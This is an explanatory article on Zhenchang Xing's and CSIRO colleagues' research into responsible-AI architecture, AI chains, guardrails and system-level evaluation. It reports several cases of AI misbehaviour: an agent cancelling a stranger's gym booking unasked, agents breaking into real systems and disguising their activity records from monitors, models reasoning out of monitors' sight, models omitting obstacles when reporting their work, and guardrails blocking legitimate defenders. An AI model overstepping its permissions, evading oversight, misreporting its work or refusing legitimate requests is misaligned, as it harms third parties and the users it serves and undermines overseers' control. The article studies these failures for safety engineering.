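# Zhenchang Xing on responsible-AI architecture and the safety of foundation-model agents

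## Who Zhenchang Xing is and why his group locates safety in the whole system

Zhenchang Xing is a software engineering researcher at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and an honorary associate professor at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. At CSIRO he leads research on software engineering for AI, which covers methods for designing, testing and documenting software that contains AI models. With Qinghua Lu, Liming Zhu, Xiwei Xu, Boming Xia and others, he has written on responsible AI, the practice of building and using AI to benefit people and society while keeping the risk of harm low. Their shared view is that safety is a property of the whole system, not just the model. The view is the group's, since nearly all of these papers are joint work, often with another first author, and Xing has said very little in his own name.

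### Career

Xing studied at Nankai University in Tianjin and received his doctorate in computer science from the University of Alberta in 2008. After a research fellowship at the National University of Singapore, he became an assistant professor at Nanyang Technological University, also in Singapore, in 2012. He moved to ANU in 2016 and to Data61, CSIRO's data and digital research unit, in March 2022. He was awarded a Hans Fischer Senior Fellowship at the Technical University of Munich's Institute for Advanced Study in 2024, according to the CV on the institute's page *Zhenchang Xing*.

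For most of this time he studied programmers and the traces they leave. UMLDiff, an algorithm he published with Eleni Stroulia in 2005, identifies what changed between two versions of a program's design. In later papers he studied what developers search for on the web and how much effort professionals spend understanding code. He also built knowledge graphs, which store facts as linked entries, from programming documentation. On the Australian National University's page *Zhenchang Xing*, he gives the question behind the work as "how can we build complex systems simply?"

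Xing began turning to AI systems at ANU, where he ran a project on software engineering for AI from 2019, and responsible AI became prominent in his work at Data61. His projects there have included work on tracing the origin of data and on the security of software supply chains. His earlier skills probably carried over, since tracing where a dataset came from is similar to tracing how a program changed.

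Xing's CSIRO staff page describes him as a Senior Principal Research Scientist and science leader of the software engineering for AI team at Data61. In May 2026, CSIRO announced that it was combining Data61 with its Manufacturing unit as CSIRO Technology and would gradually retire the Data61 brand (CSIRO, 2026). The CSIRO Staff Association, a union, reports in *CSIRO pulls the plug on Data61 with manufacturing amalgamation* (2026) that Data61 has lost 120 staff since July 2024, with early-career researchers the largest group. Among Xing's regular co-authors, Qinghua Lu leads CSIRO's Software Systems Research Group, and Liming Zhu, a former head of Data61, is a research director at CSIRO.

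### The basic concepts, in one gym booking

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, retell a case that ABC News reported in Australia. A man who was fourth on the waitlist for a gym class asked his AI assistant whether it could move him up. The assistant found that the gym's booking interface did not check whether a caller was allowed to cancel someone else's reservation. It tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue, which moved its user from fourth to third. He had not asked for that and told the assistant to reverse it at once, but it could not restore the reservation.

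The assistant was OpenClaw running on Claude, a model made by Anthropic. Claude is a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Together, OpenClaw and Claude make a foundation-model agent, software that uses such a model to break a goal into tasks and carry them out, often with external tools. Here the tool was the booking interface. A guardrail is a component outside the model that checks inputs, steps or outputs at run time and can block or change them. A guardrail that compared the name on the reservation with the user's name would have stopped the cancellation.

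A developer could also have built the assistant as an AI chain, a program that makes several model calls, each with one small job, and passes each step's output to the next. If the steps had been fixed in advance (find the class, read the waitlist, report back), the assistant would not have cancelled anything, but it would also have been less useful. Engineers record rules like "Ask the user before any step that cannot be undone" as design patterns, which are reusable solutions to recurring problems, written down with their benefits and drawbacks. A reference architecture is a larger-scale template that specifies the parts of a kind of system and how they connect.

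System-level evaluation tests the whole deployed system, including its tools, guardrails and users. Testing Claude alone would not have covered the gym's faulty interface. A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components and their origins (an SBOM for software, an AIBOM for AI systems). An investigator could use it to learn which model and which version had acted.

### The 2022 roadmap

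The programme behind these ideas began before such agents were common. *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), with Xing as the last of five authors, starts from a gap between ethical principles and research on algorithms. Governments, companies and research bodies had issued nearly a hundred frameworks of principles, but these were too general for developers to build from. AI researchers were designing algorithms with ethical properties they could define and prove mathematically, an approach that suits privacy and fairness but leaves out most of the other principles. It also has little connection with how teams specify, design and run software.

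To find out what existed in between, the group carried out a systematic literature review, which uses a fixed procedure to find and select published work. They searched five databases, kept only papers that offered a concrete solution, and ended up with 159, which they sorted into three lines of work.

Governance operates at three levels. Regulators and standards bodies act on the whole industry, for instance through independent audits. An organisation can set up an ethics committee and write contracts that define who is accountable for what. A team manages its own documentation and membership.

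For use in development, Lu and colleagues divide the principles into software qualities and functions. They treat privacy, safety, fairness and human values as qualities that engineers can specify and check, much as they check reliability. They treat transparency, human control and accountability as functions that somebody has to build, such as a way for users to challenge a decision. They also criticize monitoring after release for mostly covering outputs, such as a model's accuracy, and neglecting outcomes, meaning whether the system behaves acceptably where people use it.

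The roadmap is most concrete about the design of the system itself. Its patterns include a kill switch, a guard that lets the AI component run only under predefined conditions, a "black box" that records decisions for later investigation, and a fallback that returns the system to its state before a decision. The gym case shows a difficulty with the fallback, because an agent can undo an action only if the other party's software allows it, and the gym's software did not.

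The review is evidence of what people had proposed by 2022. Lu and colleagues did not measure whether systems built with these patterns do less harm, and they list a proper pattern catalogue among the things still missing. Most of the patterns also suit a component that passes its decision to other software to carry out, while an agent that chooses its own route to a goal is harder to build safeguards around.

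### The system-level argument

The roadmap contains an early version of the group's central claim that AI and non-AI components may behave in new ways when combined, so developers have to consider ethics across all the components and their connections. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia, Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), of which Xing is the fourth author, gives the example of a self-parking car. A good score for its object-recognition model does not make the car safe, because the car must also manoeuvre precisely and avoid obstacles.

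The full form of the argument is older than either paper and comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that studies accidents in complex technology. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) takes from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson the lesson that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". With a safe model in the place of a reliable component, the argument runs as follows:

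1. A model is one component of an AI system.
2. Harm can arise in any component or in the interaction of several.
3. So a safe model is not sufficient for a safe system.
4. Other components can stop a model's errors before they do harm.
5. So a safe model is not necessary for a safe system either.

A deployed model is one component among several, but the components don't necessarily matter equally. In an agent, the model chooses the plan and much of the other software only carries it out, so the model may account for a far larger share of the risk than it does in the parking car.

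The incidents of 2026 support the claim that harm can start in any part. In third-party security exercises, agents using Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The agents had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines online, and some of the systems they reached had weak passwords or no login. In the gym case, the harm came from parts interacting. People couldn't reach the unprotected operation through the ordinary booking screens, so the missing check mattered little until an agent could call the interface directly. Lu and Bengio chose these cases as warnings, and most come from unusual test conditions, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

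So a safe model is not enough, at least while it depends on the rest of the system for its information about the world. A better model can make up for some faults elsewhere. In the Anthropic exercises, an older model carried on after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer one stopped. But the newer model stopped because it had found signs of the mistake, and without them it would have had no evidence to act on. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) adds a simpler reason not to rely on training safety into the model. Even a well-aligned model can fail when it meets a new hazard, and if its training is the only safeguard, no external mechanism can stop the robot from acting on the model's decision.

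The claim that a safe model is not necessary is much harder to defend. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) illustrates it with AI weather prediction in aviation, where the surrounding system can keep a wrong forecast from endangering anyone. That reasoning works for a component that is sometimes wrong, but it does not obviously carry over to one that looks for ways around the controls. In an OpenAI security evaluation, the controls became one of the agents' targets. Agents exploited a flaw in the service that supplied their software packages, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Lu and Bengio, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through that same service, and some developed methods for making the activity record show one command when they had run another.

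Present guardrails are also fairly weak. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for computer-using agents, reports that the best guardrail is 79.9% accurate on single actions and substantially less accurate on actions from tasks with added hazards. An agent without a guardrail finished 37.8% of those tasks unsafely, and guardrails that do well elsewhere may barely change that result. So other components can make up for an unsafe model in principle, and they do in narrow uses, but nobody has yet shown that they can do so reliably for capable agents.

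### When the weights are public

A more basic objection is that a guardrail outside the model protects people only while the system's operator keeps it in place. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download them and run the model without the guardrails, so some of the safety has to be in the model itself.

The Chinese company Moonshot acted on this reasoning in October 2026. Before the open release of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. An openly released model needs safety measures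 within the model, like this one, because users cannot strip them off as they could an external filter. But this measure did not achieve much, since it lowered the score by less than ten points while other training had added far more.

The objection shows that the system-level argument relies on the assumption that the people who assemble the system want it to be safe. That is reasonable for a hospital or a bank, but an attacker who downloads a model also assembles a system, and has no reason to include a guard or a kill switch. One could define "the system" broadly enough to include the attacker's targets, with their passwords and unpatched software. Defences there would help, but the AI's developer controls almost none of that larger system.

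The group can reply that it asks for safety in both the model and the system around it. Lu and Bengio write that safety "is addressed at two connected levels", and they pair system controls with Bengio's proposal for a supervisory model that predicts the consequences of actions without pursuing goals of its own. Xing is not an author of that paper, but the 2024 paper he co-wrote also covers both levels and includes tests of a general model for hazardous behaviour before deployment. Yet Xia and colleagues emphasise guardrails outside the model over those built in through training, and for open weights that priority should be reversed. With this reply, the group can still claim that a safe model is not enough, but it has to concede that openly published models must themselves be safe.

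### What Zhu and Xing have said for themselves

CSIRO's article *The decades‑old ‘AI alignment problem’ has finally become a reality* (17 August 2026) is also about how to divide the work between model and system. It is by Liming Zhu, and Xing is not named as an author. Zhu describes alignment as the problem of an agent that reaches its goal by means its user never intended, and doubts that more rules will solve it, since nobody can predict every route a capable agent might find. Zhu argues that it is easier to recognise a bad plan once it includes a stated step such as cancelling somebody else's booking. A supervisory AI could check plans for such steps, but it can also be wrong, so Zhu would combine it with software rules, security controls, monitoring, reversible actions and human approval for critical steps.

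Zhu also reports that when Hugging Face tried to use AI models to analyse the attack on its systems, the models' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Adding guardrails therefore does not automatically make a system safer. Zhu suggests that organisations and countries may need to govern the supervision themselves instead of leaving it to an overseas provider. This is a political position that cannot be attributed to Xing.

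The main record of Xing speaking for himself about AI is the abstract of *Testing Generative Large Language Model* (2023), a keynote he gave at a Melbourne workshop that May. He observes that every prompt in effect creates a customised version of a language model, with different abilities and outputs from other versions. He asks whether testers can ever examine the model itself or "only test the appearances of a specific customized version". If they can only test a version, testing the bare model reveals little about how it behaves inside a product, which supports the group's focus on whole systems. But tests of a whole system would also be limited, since their results would hold only for the version tested. Xing offered the talk as thoughts "or even confusion" and expected some of his suggestions to be wrong. The harms he names are ethical issues and hallucinations, which are false statements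 that a model presents as fact. He does not mention catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes a disaster on the scale of a society or of humanity, and no known talk or interview of his addresses it.

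## How agents are put together: AI chains, reference architectures and guardrails

In his Melbourne keynote, Xing treated each prompt as creating its own version of a language model. A month later, he and his co-authors released two papers on building software from such prompts, both named after their tool, Prompt Sapper. Xing, Huang and colleagues (2023) explain the idea, and Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), with Xing as fourth author, describe the tool and test it with users.

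### AI chains and Prompt Sapper

When one long prompt covers a whole task and the answer is wrong, a developer cannot easily tell which part of the prompt failed. An AI chain avoids this by giving each step to a separate "worker". A worker can be a prompt, an older model trained for a single purpose, or ordinary code, which Xing and colleagues still prefer for exact logic. The developer can then test each worker separately, trace an error to it and replace it without changing the rest.

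The chain also sets the order of the steps, using conditions and loops. Cheng and colleagues give the example of PCR-Chain, an earlier program that repairs code. One step judges whether the code contains an error, and the repair step runs only if it finds one. Judging is easier than repairing, and checking first keeps the model from damaging code that was already correct.

Each step added when a task is split is another chance for error. If ten workers each get their step right 95% of the time and nothing checks their output, the whole chain is right only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). A long chain therefore needs workers that validate outputs, which Xing and colleagues include among their nine standard types.

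Xing and his colleagues place AI chains between chatbots such as ChatGPT, where a person directs every exchange, and agents such as AutoGPT, which plan for themselves. In a chain, the person decides the requirements and judges the result, while the AI drafts and runs the steps in between. Developing a chain has four stages: explore, design, build and deploy.

Cheng and colleagues demonstrate the tool with a quiz maker. The user begins with a vague request, "Automatically generate questions", and a chatbot asks what kind. After two answers, the description specifies multiple-choice maths questions at a difficulty the user can set. A second assistant turns this into three steps (write the questions, write the answer options, give the correct answer) and suggests three prompts for each. The user can edit all of it, and in this example would need to, because one prompt suggested for the first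 step already covers the correct answer and three wrong ones, which the other two steps are meant to produce.

The tool then converts the steps into blocks that the user drags into place. Each block holds an input, a prompt and an "engine", meaning the model or program that runs it. In debugging mode the chain stops after every block, so the user can read the intermediate result and change the prompt before going on. The finished chain can run as a web service.

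In the main user study, 18 people aged 18 to 25 each built small question-answering services in Python, with the full tool, and with a version that had only the blocks. They took an average of 1,689 seconds with the full tool, about 29% less than the 2,366 seconds they took in Python. The number of tasks they completed correctly did not differ significantly. Screen recordings suggest that participants spent the extra time on Python mistakes and on looking up how to call each model, both of which the blocks help users avoid.

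The AI assistants contributed little to that saving. Participants using only the blocks took 1,751 seconds, which was not significantly longer than with the full tool. Participants also worked from written instructions that gave the general approach, so the study did not test whether the tool helps people split up a problem of their own. In a second study, 12 students brought their own ideas. Of the 24 chains that the assistant drafted, 18 ran unchanged and six needed small changes to the prompts, but there was no comparison group. The tool is meant for people who cannot program, but everyone in the first study had learned Python and everyone in the second was studying a computing subject.

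Neither study measured safety. Xing and colleagues leave responsible AI to future work and plan to add risk assessment, design patterns and bills of materials to the tool.

### Testing a chain

Prompt Sapper lets users test single workers, combinations of workers and the whole chain, but Cheng and colleagues call current practice ad hoc. Xing had raised the underlying problem in his keynote at the DeepTest workshop on 15 May 2023, when he asked whether three established testing methods would still work on large language models. In differential testing, a tester gives two programs the same input and compares the results. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. In adversarial testing, the tester searches for inputs that make the program fail.

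These methods suit a model with one defined task, such as labelling images. An open-ended request often has many acceptable answers, so a difference between two outputs may not be an error. Xing raises this problem in his abstract but does not offer a replacement method. Cheng and colleagues repeat his question about testing only a customised version of the model, and add that providers keep updating the underlying model. Because of these updates, a chain that has passed its tests may later behave differently.

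### The reference architecture for whole systems

An AI chain is one way to arrange calls to a model. *A Reference Architecture for Designing Foundation Model Based Systems* (Lu, Zhu, Xu, Xing and Whittle, 2024) also covers everything around those calls, using a template with three layers.

The operator deploys the system layer, which consists of the models, the agents, the data they search and the components that prepare prompts or refuse harmful ones. One of its patterns is to offer a model only through a cloud service, so that users cannot run it locally without restrictions. This is no longer possible once a developer has published the model's weights.

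The operation layer monitors the system while it runs. It includes guardrails, a verifier that checks outputs, a risk assessor and a log of each component's inputs and outputs. The supply chain layer covers how developers train or buy the components, and includes registries that record each component's version and origin.

Lu and colleagues also set out seven design decisions, and for most of them the right choice depends on the system.

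| Decision | One option | The alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the model | Train it in-house: full control, very high cost | Use or adapt an outside model: much cheaper, little control over its training |
| Number of models | A chain of several: easy to swap one out | One very large model: may perform better, but ties the operator to a provider |
| Size of the other components | Small: easy to replace as models take over their work | Large: less communication between parts |
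| Checking of answers | None: fast and cheap | A human or AI verifier: slower, better where errors are serious |
| Finding out the user's goal | Read the prompt | Also watch the screen, clicks or gestures: more initiative by the system |
| Number of agents | One: enough for simple tasks | Several: can handle complex tasks, harder to design |
| Showing the process | "Think aloud": builds trust, may reveal confidential material | "Think silently": protects that material, explains less |

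How answers are checked affects safety most directly. Lu and colleagues recommend a verifier where accuracy and trustworthiness are critical, and accept automatic answers with periodic checks where speed and cost matter more. This leaves much of the decision to the operator, who pays for the verifier but may not be the one harmed by a wrong answer.

### A forecast, two years on

The third decision in the table is based on a forecast. In the July 2024 version of the paper, Lu and colleagues describe systems made of many narrow models and much ordinary software. They expect one foundation model to connect the other parts within five years, passing data between them and coordinating their work. They expect foundation models to have absorbed most of those parts within ten years, leaving either a short chain of foundation models or a single huge one, with a few non-AI components.

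The five-year stage has arrived early. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three commercial or open-source frameworks. In all three, a foundation model chooses among separate tools for jobs such as reading a calendar or listing a customer's orders. The models have taken over much of the planning, and calling tools in the wrong order accounted for at most 4.4% of any model's failures.

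The tools are still in use, with 81 in the benchmark, and some will probably never disappear. A booking system, for example, holds records that belong to a business, and being more capable does not give a model the right to change them.

The forecast is also hard to reconcile with the group's view that safety belongs to the whole system. Lu and colleagues expect models eventually to absorb most components in all three layers, one of which contains the guardrails. A model that had absorbed its own guardrails would have no outside check. Their ten-year sketch keeps risk assessment as a separate component, but they give no rule for deciding which safety functions must stay outside the model.

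### The architecture for agents

*Towards Responsible Generative AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) narrows the template to agents. Xing is the fourth of six authors. The paper, first released in 2023, is based on a systematic literature review of 57 studies and the team's experience building an agent for scientific discovery.

An agent built on this template starts by working out the goal. A passive goal creator uses what the user types, while a proactive one also uses the screen contents, mouse clicks or eye movements. The agent then writes prompts for the model, usually from a standard form.

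Its short-term memory is whatever fits into the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Its long-term memory is stored outside the window, and the agent has to retrieve an item before the model can use it.

The agent can plan along a single path, with one next step at each point, or generate several possible next steps and compare them. It can also have the same model, a different model or agent, or a person review the plan. The execution engine then carries out the tasks, picks tools, tracks progress and, if necessary, brings in other agents. Groups of agents can settle a question by voting, dividing up roles or debating.

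The safety functions, including guardrails, come as plugins. A continuous risk assessor measures risk while the agent runs. A black box recorder stores the inputs, outputs and intermediate data of every component. An explainer describes what the agent can do and why it did something, although Lu and colleagues concede that such explanations are hard to verify. The agent can also use the registries in the supply chain layer to refuse tools of doubtful origin.

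Many of these ideas come from the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of practices for governing and engineering AI systems. Xing's regular colleagues Lu, Zhu, Xu, Whittle, Zowghi and Jacquet wrote it without him.

### One request past four guardrails

Suppose a receptionist at a clinic asks an agent to move Maria Rossi's appointment to Friday and email her the new time, and the request includes Maria's date of birth. The example is invented, but the guardrails are the ones Lu and colleagues describe.

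1. The input guardrail replaces the name and date of birth with a code before the prompt goes to an outside company's model. Software at the clinic keeps the key that links the code to the patient.
2. The agent searches the clinic's records, which return the appointment together with the doctor's notes. The retrieval guardrail removes the notes, because the task does not need them.
3. The model proposes one call to the calendar and one to the email program. The execution guardrail compares both with a list of permitted actions, and only then does the clinic's software put the real name and address back in. A call that sent the notes to another address would stop here.
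4. The output guardrail checks the reply to the receptionist and deletes, for instance, the name of another patient who has the slot before.

Intermediate guardrails can check the steps in between. None of these checks can fully replace another. If the input guardrail misses the name, the outside company receives it before the next check runs.

The recorder creates a privacy problem if it stores the input to every component, because it then keeps the personal data that the input guardrail removed. Lu and colleagues suggest an immutable log based on a blockchain, which preserves evidence but makes it very hard to erase a patient's details later.

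### What the evaluations show

Lu and colleagues evaluated both architectures by mapping existing systems onto them, checking whether each system's parts had a place in the template. For the system architecture they used their own chatbot, which answers CSIRO scientists' questions about AI risk. It runs on GPT-4, searches a database of AI incidents, rejects unrelated questions and lets a human expert correct its answers. The registry of its components was still under construction. They concluded that the architecture was complete and usable, but they had derived it partly from their own projects, so its good fit with one of them is weak evidence.

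They chose two outside systems for the agent architecture. MetaGPT assigns the roles in a software team to several agents, and HuggingGPT uses a language model to pick other AI models for a task. Both have an explainer, but MetaGPT has no black box recorder and HuggingGPT has no guardrails. The comparison doesn't mention a continuous risk assessor for either. MetaGPT's guardrails are constraints that each role must follow, which seem closer to instructions for the model than to a separate component that can stop it.

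So the template fitted both agents even though each lacked at least one of the main safety parts. Mapping can show that an architecture has the right vocabulary for describing agents, but not that an agent built to the full template causes less harm. Nobody in these papers tested that by building the same agent with and without the plugins.

### The Swiss cheese model

*Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety* (Shamsujjoha, Lu, Zhao and Zhu, 2024) develops the guardrails much further. Xing is again not an author, but the paper builds on the agent architecture he co-wrote. The name comes from the idea in risk management that every layer of protection has holes, like a slice of Swiss cheese, but an accident happens only when the holes line up.

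From 32 studies they derive three ways to decide where a layer belongs. The first is by quality attribute, of which they list 14, including privacy, fairness and traceability. The second is by pipeline stage, which can be the prompt, the intermediate results or the final result. The third is by artifact, meaning something the agent uses or produces, such as its goals, memory, plans and tools. One layer might protect privacy in prompts and another the security of tools. Besides blocking a step, a guardrail can flag it, change it, retry it, postpone it or ask a person, among other options.

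Layered guardrails help less if they tend to miss the same harmful actions. Suppose three guardrails each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their failures are independent, 0.1% of harmful actions get through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If all three miss the same actions, 10% get through, and the second and third guardrails add nothing. Even if a shared weakness lets only 2% of harmful actions past all three, the total that gets through is at least twenty times the figure for independent guardrails.

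The calculation also assumes that all three layers look for the same harm and can still prevent it. In the clinic, the later guardrails could not stop the first leak. False alarms also add up across layers. If three independent guardrails each block 1% of legitimate actions, together they block almost 3%.

Shamsujjoha and colleagues write that gaps in one layer are often covered by another, but they place operational validation outside the scope of their paper, so they have no figures on how much the gaps overlap. Running different versions of a foundation model side by side, a method included in the agent architecture, could reduce the overlap. It would help less if the versions shared most of their training data.

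### Guardrails in 2026

Naik and colleagues supply some of the missing measurements. Their benchmark has 580 scenarios in areas such as email, finance and customer service. In 182 of them, a tool returns a problem such as an error, incomplete data or a hidden malicious instruction. They added three guardrails that check, before each tool call runs, whether its details are valid, whether the agent has skipped a necessary tool and whether the call is needed at all. When a call fails a check, the agent gets feedback and up to two more attempts before the guardrail blocks the call and alerts a person.

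With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent's model, the guardrails fixed 30 of 151 failures and turned 2 of 429 successes into failures. The success rate rose from 74% to 79%, and 123 scenarios still failed. Across six models, the gain ranged from 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points. Safety instructions in the prompt were less effective than the guardrails for every model and made GPT-5.2 Pro slightly worse. This is a reason not to treat MetaGPT's written constraints as equivalent to a separate check.

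The result is encouraging but narrow. Many of the failures were ordinary mistakes, such as creating a calendar event without checking for conflicts, and the main results do not show separately how well the guardrails worked against malicious instructions. All three guardrails ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also generated the scenarios and graded the answers, so a blind spot in that model could affect every layer and the grading. Most of the authors work for Vectara, which sells one of the three frameworks they tested.

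*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues for the same kind of design. It separates monitoring from intervention, and distinguishes physically safe actions, decisions that suit the situation and behaviour that matches what people intend. It also proposes designing the layers together, partly by aligning how they represent the world. This could make the layers faster and let them be less cautious than they must be now, but layers that share a representation may also share its errors. Because the paper is about robots, its argument applies only partly to software agents.

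Other evidence from 2026 counts against checks that rely on a model's written reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

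One of these properties is that a model needs to write out its working to solve a hard problem. The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 reports the institute's figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take the student up to about six minutes.

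This weakens the "think aloud" pattern, along with any guardrail that inspects reasoning, because text that looks harmless may leave out the step that mattered. A guardrail on tool calls can still inspect each call, since an agent cannot change a booking without contacting the booking system. But it may have to assess the call without information about the agent's goal.

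## How AI systems are tested, measured and assessed for risk

The guardrail figures above come from benchmarks, in which researchers give an agent a fixed set of tasks and count its successes. In 2024, Xia, Zhu, Lu and Xing presented a framework that places such tests among the other checks an AI system needs. The framework defines terms and sorts evaluations into types, but they do not use it to evaluate any system.

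### Why the words cause trouble

Machine-learning developers, software engineers and regulators use the same words for different kinds of work. In machine learning, "validation" means checking a newly trained model on data kept aside from training, while "testing" means checking on a separate set how well the model handles new examples. In software engineering, validation means confirming that a product does what its users need. People in governance care mostly about risks to the public. If a supplier says it has "validated" a parking system, a carmaker or regulator could easily take the word to mean more than the supplier intended.

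Xia and Zhu use "evaluation" as the general term for judging a model or system against criteria, whether or not anyone runs it. Testing is evaluation that involves running the model or system on chosen cases and comparing the results with the expected ones. Benchmarking compares it with a public standard. Verification checks whether it meets its written requirements, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. A car that stops 30 centimetres from the kerb, as its specification requires, passes verification but may fail validation if drivers need it to park closer.

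Risk assessment and impact assessment both concern effects beyond the product. A risk assessment estimates how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. An impact assessment covers wider and slower effects on people and society.

### The grid

The framework separates models from whole systems, and narrow AI from general AI. Narrow AI does a specific task or set of tasks. General AI can handle many tasks, including some its developers never intended.

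| | Narrow AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Quality and risk; accuracy | Quality and risk; accuracy; capability |
| System | Quality and risk; accuracy and correctness | Quality and risk; accuracy and correctness; capability |

Quality covers properties such as robustness, security and fairness, and risk covers the harm that could result if those properties are poor. Accuracy is how faithfully the model or system carries out its task. Correctness applies only to systems and means that the whole product performs its specified functions and meets its users' expectations.

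A self-parking car is an example of narrow AI. Testers can measure its model's accuracy by counting the obstacles it recognises, and its robustness by repeating the count in rain. The system's correctness depends on whether the car parks in the space without hitting anything, which also involves the steering and brakes. System quality also includes usability and maintainability.

Capability means everything a general AI can do, including unplanned and dangerous things. Xia and Zhu recommend benchmarks for an initial assessment, followed by red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. In January 2023, Terry Yue Zhuo, Yujin Huang, Chunyang Chen and Xing published an early diagnostic test of ChatGPT that covered bias, reliability, robustness and toxicity.

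For a general system, the evaluator also has to find out how tools, guardrails and users change what the model can do. In the invented clinic agent from the previous section, the model on its own can write an email containing a patient's notes, but it can send the email only if somebody has connected the model to an email program.

The grid has two weak points. It omits capability tests for narrow AI, although narrow models can also have dangerous uses. A model built to design medicines may also be able to design poisons. Xia and Zhu also leave the integration of AI and non-AI components outside the paper's scope, though they call it critical. This omission is awkward because their framework is built on the idea that parts behave differently in combination, and the gym booking went wrong where AI and non-AI components met.

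### Judging guardrails, and who does the judging

The framework has three criteria for guardrails. They should be generalisable, working across different models and settings. They should be customisable, so that a deployer can fit them to local needs. When a driver's hands leave the wheel, for example, a guardrail might give a warning in one region and slow the car down in another. Guardrails should also align with safety, ethical and legal standards.

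Xia and Zhu deliberately use three criteria to judge a guardrail's characteristics, not its effectiveness, so a guardrail could meet all three and still miss most harmful actions. A buyer would also need measurements like those of Naik and colleagues.

The framework also spreads evaluation across the supply chain, because a producer's internal tests tend to exclude the other organisations involved. It adapts a scheme from NIST, the US standards agency, to link evaluations with stages of development and six kinds of stakeholder. With Xia and Zhu's definitions, the work on a parking car could be divided like this:

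| Stakeholder | In this example | What it is well placed to evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | Company that trains the recognition model | Training data and the model's accuracy |
| Provider | Carmaker that sells the parking feature | The whole car, including its guardrails |
| Partner | Outside test laboratory | Either of these, independently |
| Deployer | Car-sharing company | Performance on its own streets, with its own customers |
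| User | Driver | Whether the feature does what the driver needs |
| Affected entity | Pedestrian | Harm that the others may not notice |

The pedestrian never agreed to use the car and cannot test it. People in that position take part in evaluation mostly through complaint channels.

### The same model in different surroundings

If a model's surroundings change its behaviour, a result for the model alone will not apply to every product built on it. One case is OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, released in November 2026. According to the company's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they performed much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more often left out known obstacles, such as a missing file, when reporting on their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that instructions added in Codex, the company's coding agent,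 substantially reduced these omissions.

This supports the framework, because the instructions changed the behaviour without a change of model. A test without the instructions would overstate the problem for people who use Codex, while a test of Codex would understate it for a company that builds its own agent on the same model without such instructions.

But the support is limited. The model has to follow the instructions for them to work, so this safeguard still relies on the model it is meant to correct. Separate guardrails did better than prompt instructions in the benchmark by Naik and colleagues. OpenAI was also reporting on its own product, and a substantial reduction still leaves some omissions, so a user who reads that a task is finished cannot tell whether anything was omitted.

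### Evaluation that continues after release

Xing is also the fourth of six authors on a later paper, *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which starts from two established ways of writing software. In test-driven development, programmers write a test before the code that has to pass it. In behaviour-driven development, they agree with users on scenarios of the form "given this situation, when this happens, then the software does that". Both assume stable requirements and a clear pass or fail, but an agent may have several acceptable ways to do a job and may meet situations nobody wrote down.

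To see how people currently evaluate agents, Xing and colleagues did a multivocal review, which combines published research with material from outside academia. They searched in June 2024 and included 134 academic sources and 27 tools, frameworks and platforms.

| What the review counted | Academic sources (of 134) | Tools and platforms (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation only before deployment | 125 | 12 |
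| Continuous evaluation | 6 | 11 |
| Evaluation mainly of the model | 89 | 4 |
| Anything beyond fixed test cases | 3 | 5 |
| Results used to improve the agent | 39 | 22 |
| Automated evaluators only | 118 | 12 |

Xia and colleagues conclude that industry takes a more practical view than academia. The comparison is not quite fair, since academic benchmarks are usually meant to be run before release, while companies build monitoring platforms to run continuously. A tool's features also don't show how its customers use it. The counts for academic work on models, on systems and on both (89, 29 and 16) are identical to those for overall scores, intermediate steps and a mixture of the two. These figures need checking, because the two classifications may coincide or one may have been copied from the other by mistake.

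The process model from Xing and colleagues begins with an evaluation plan. The team collects the users' goals, the legal and governance requirements and the agent's initial design. It then turns the goals into testable scenarios, looks for weak points in the design and prioritizes the most serious risks. For an agent that drafts contracts, the team would use the scenarios to check that the cases it cites are real and the statutes are current.

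The team evaluates the agent offline, under controlled conditions, while developing or revising it, and online, while it is working for users. Online results can lead to immediate adjustments or send the agent back for redevelopment, where the team may change a prompt, a tool, the architecture or the model. The team records failures and corrections and updates its test cases as conditions change. Automated evaluators assess large numbers of cases, and human experts review those where a mistake would be serious.

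If the clinic agent booked two patients into one slot, the staff would log the failure, add a double-booking scenario to the tests and fix the calendar check. They would then rerun the old scenarios to check that the fix had not broken anything else.

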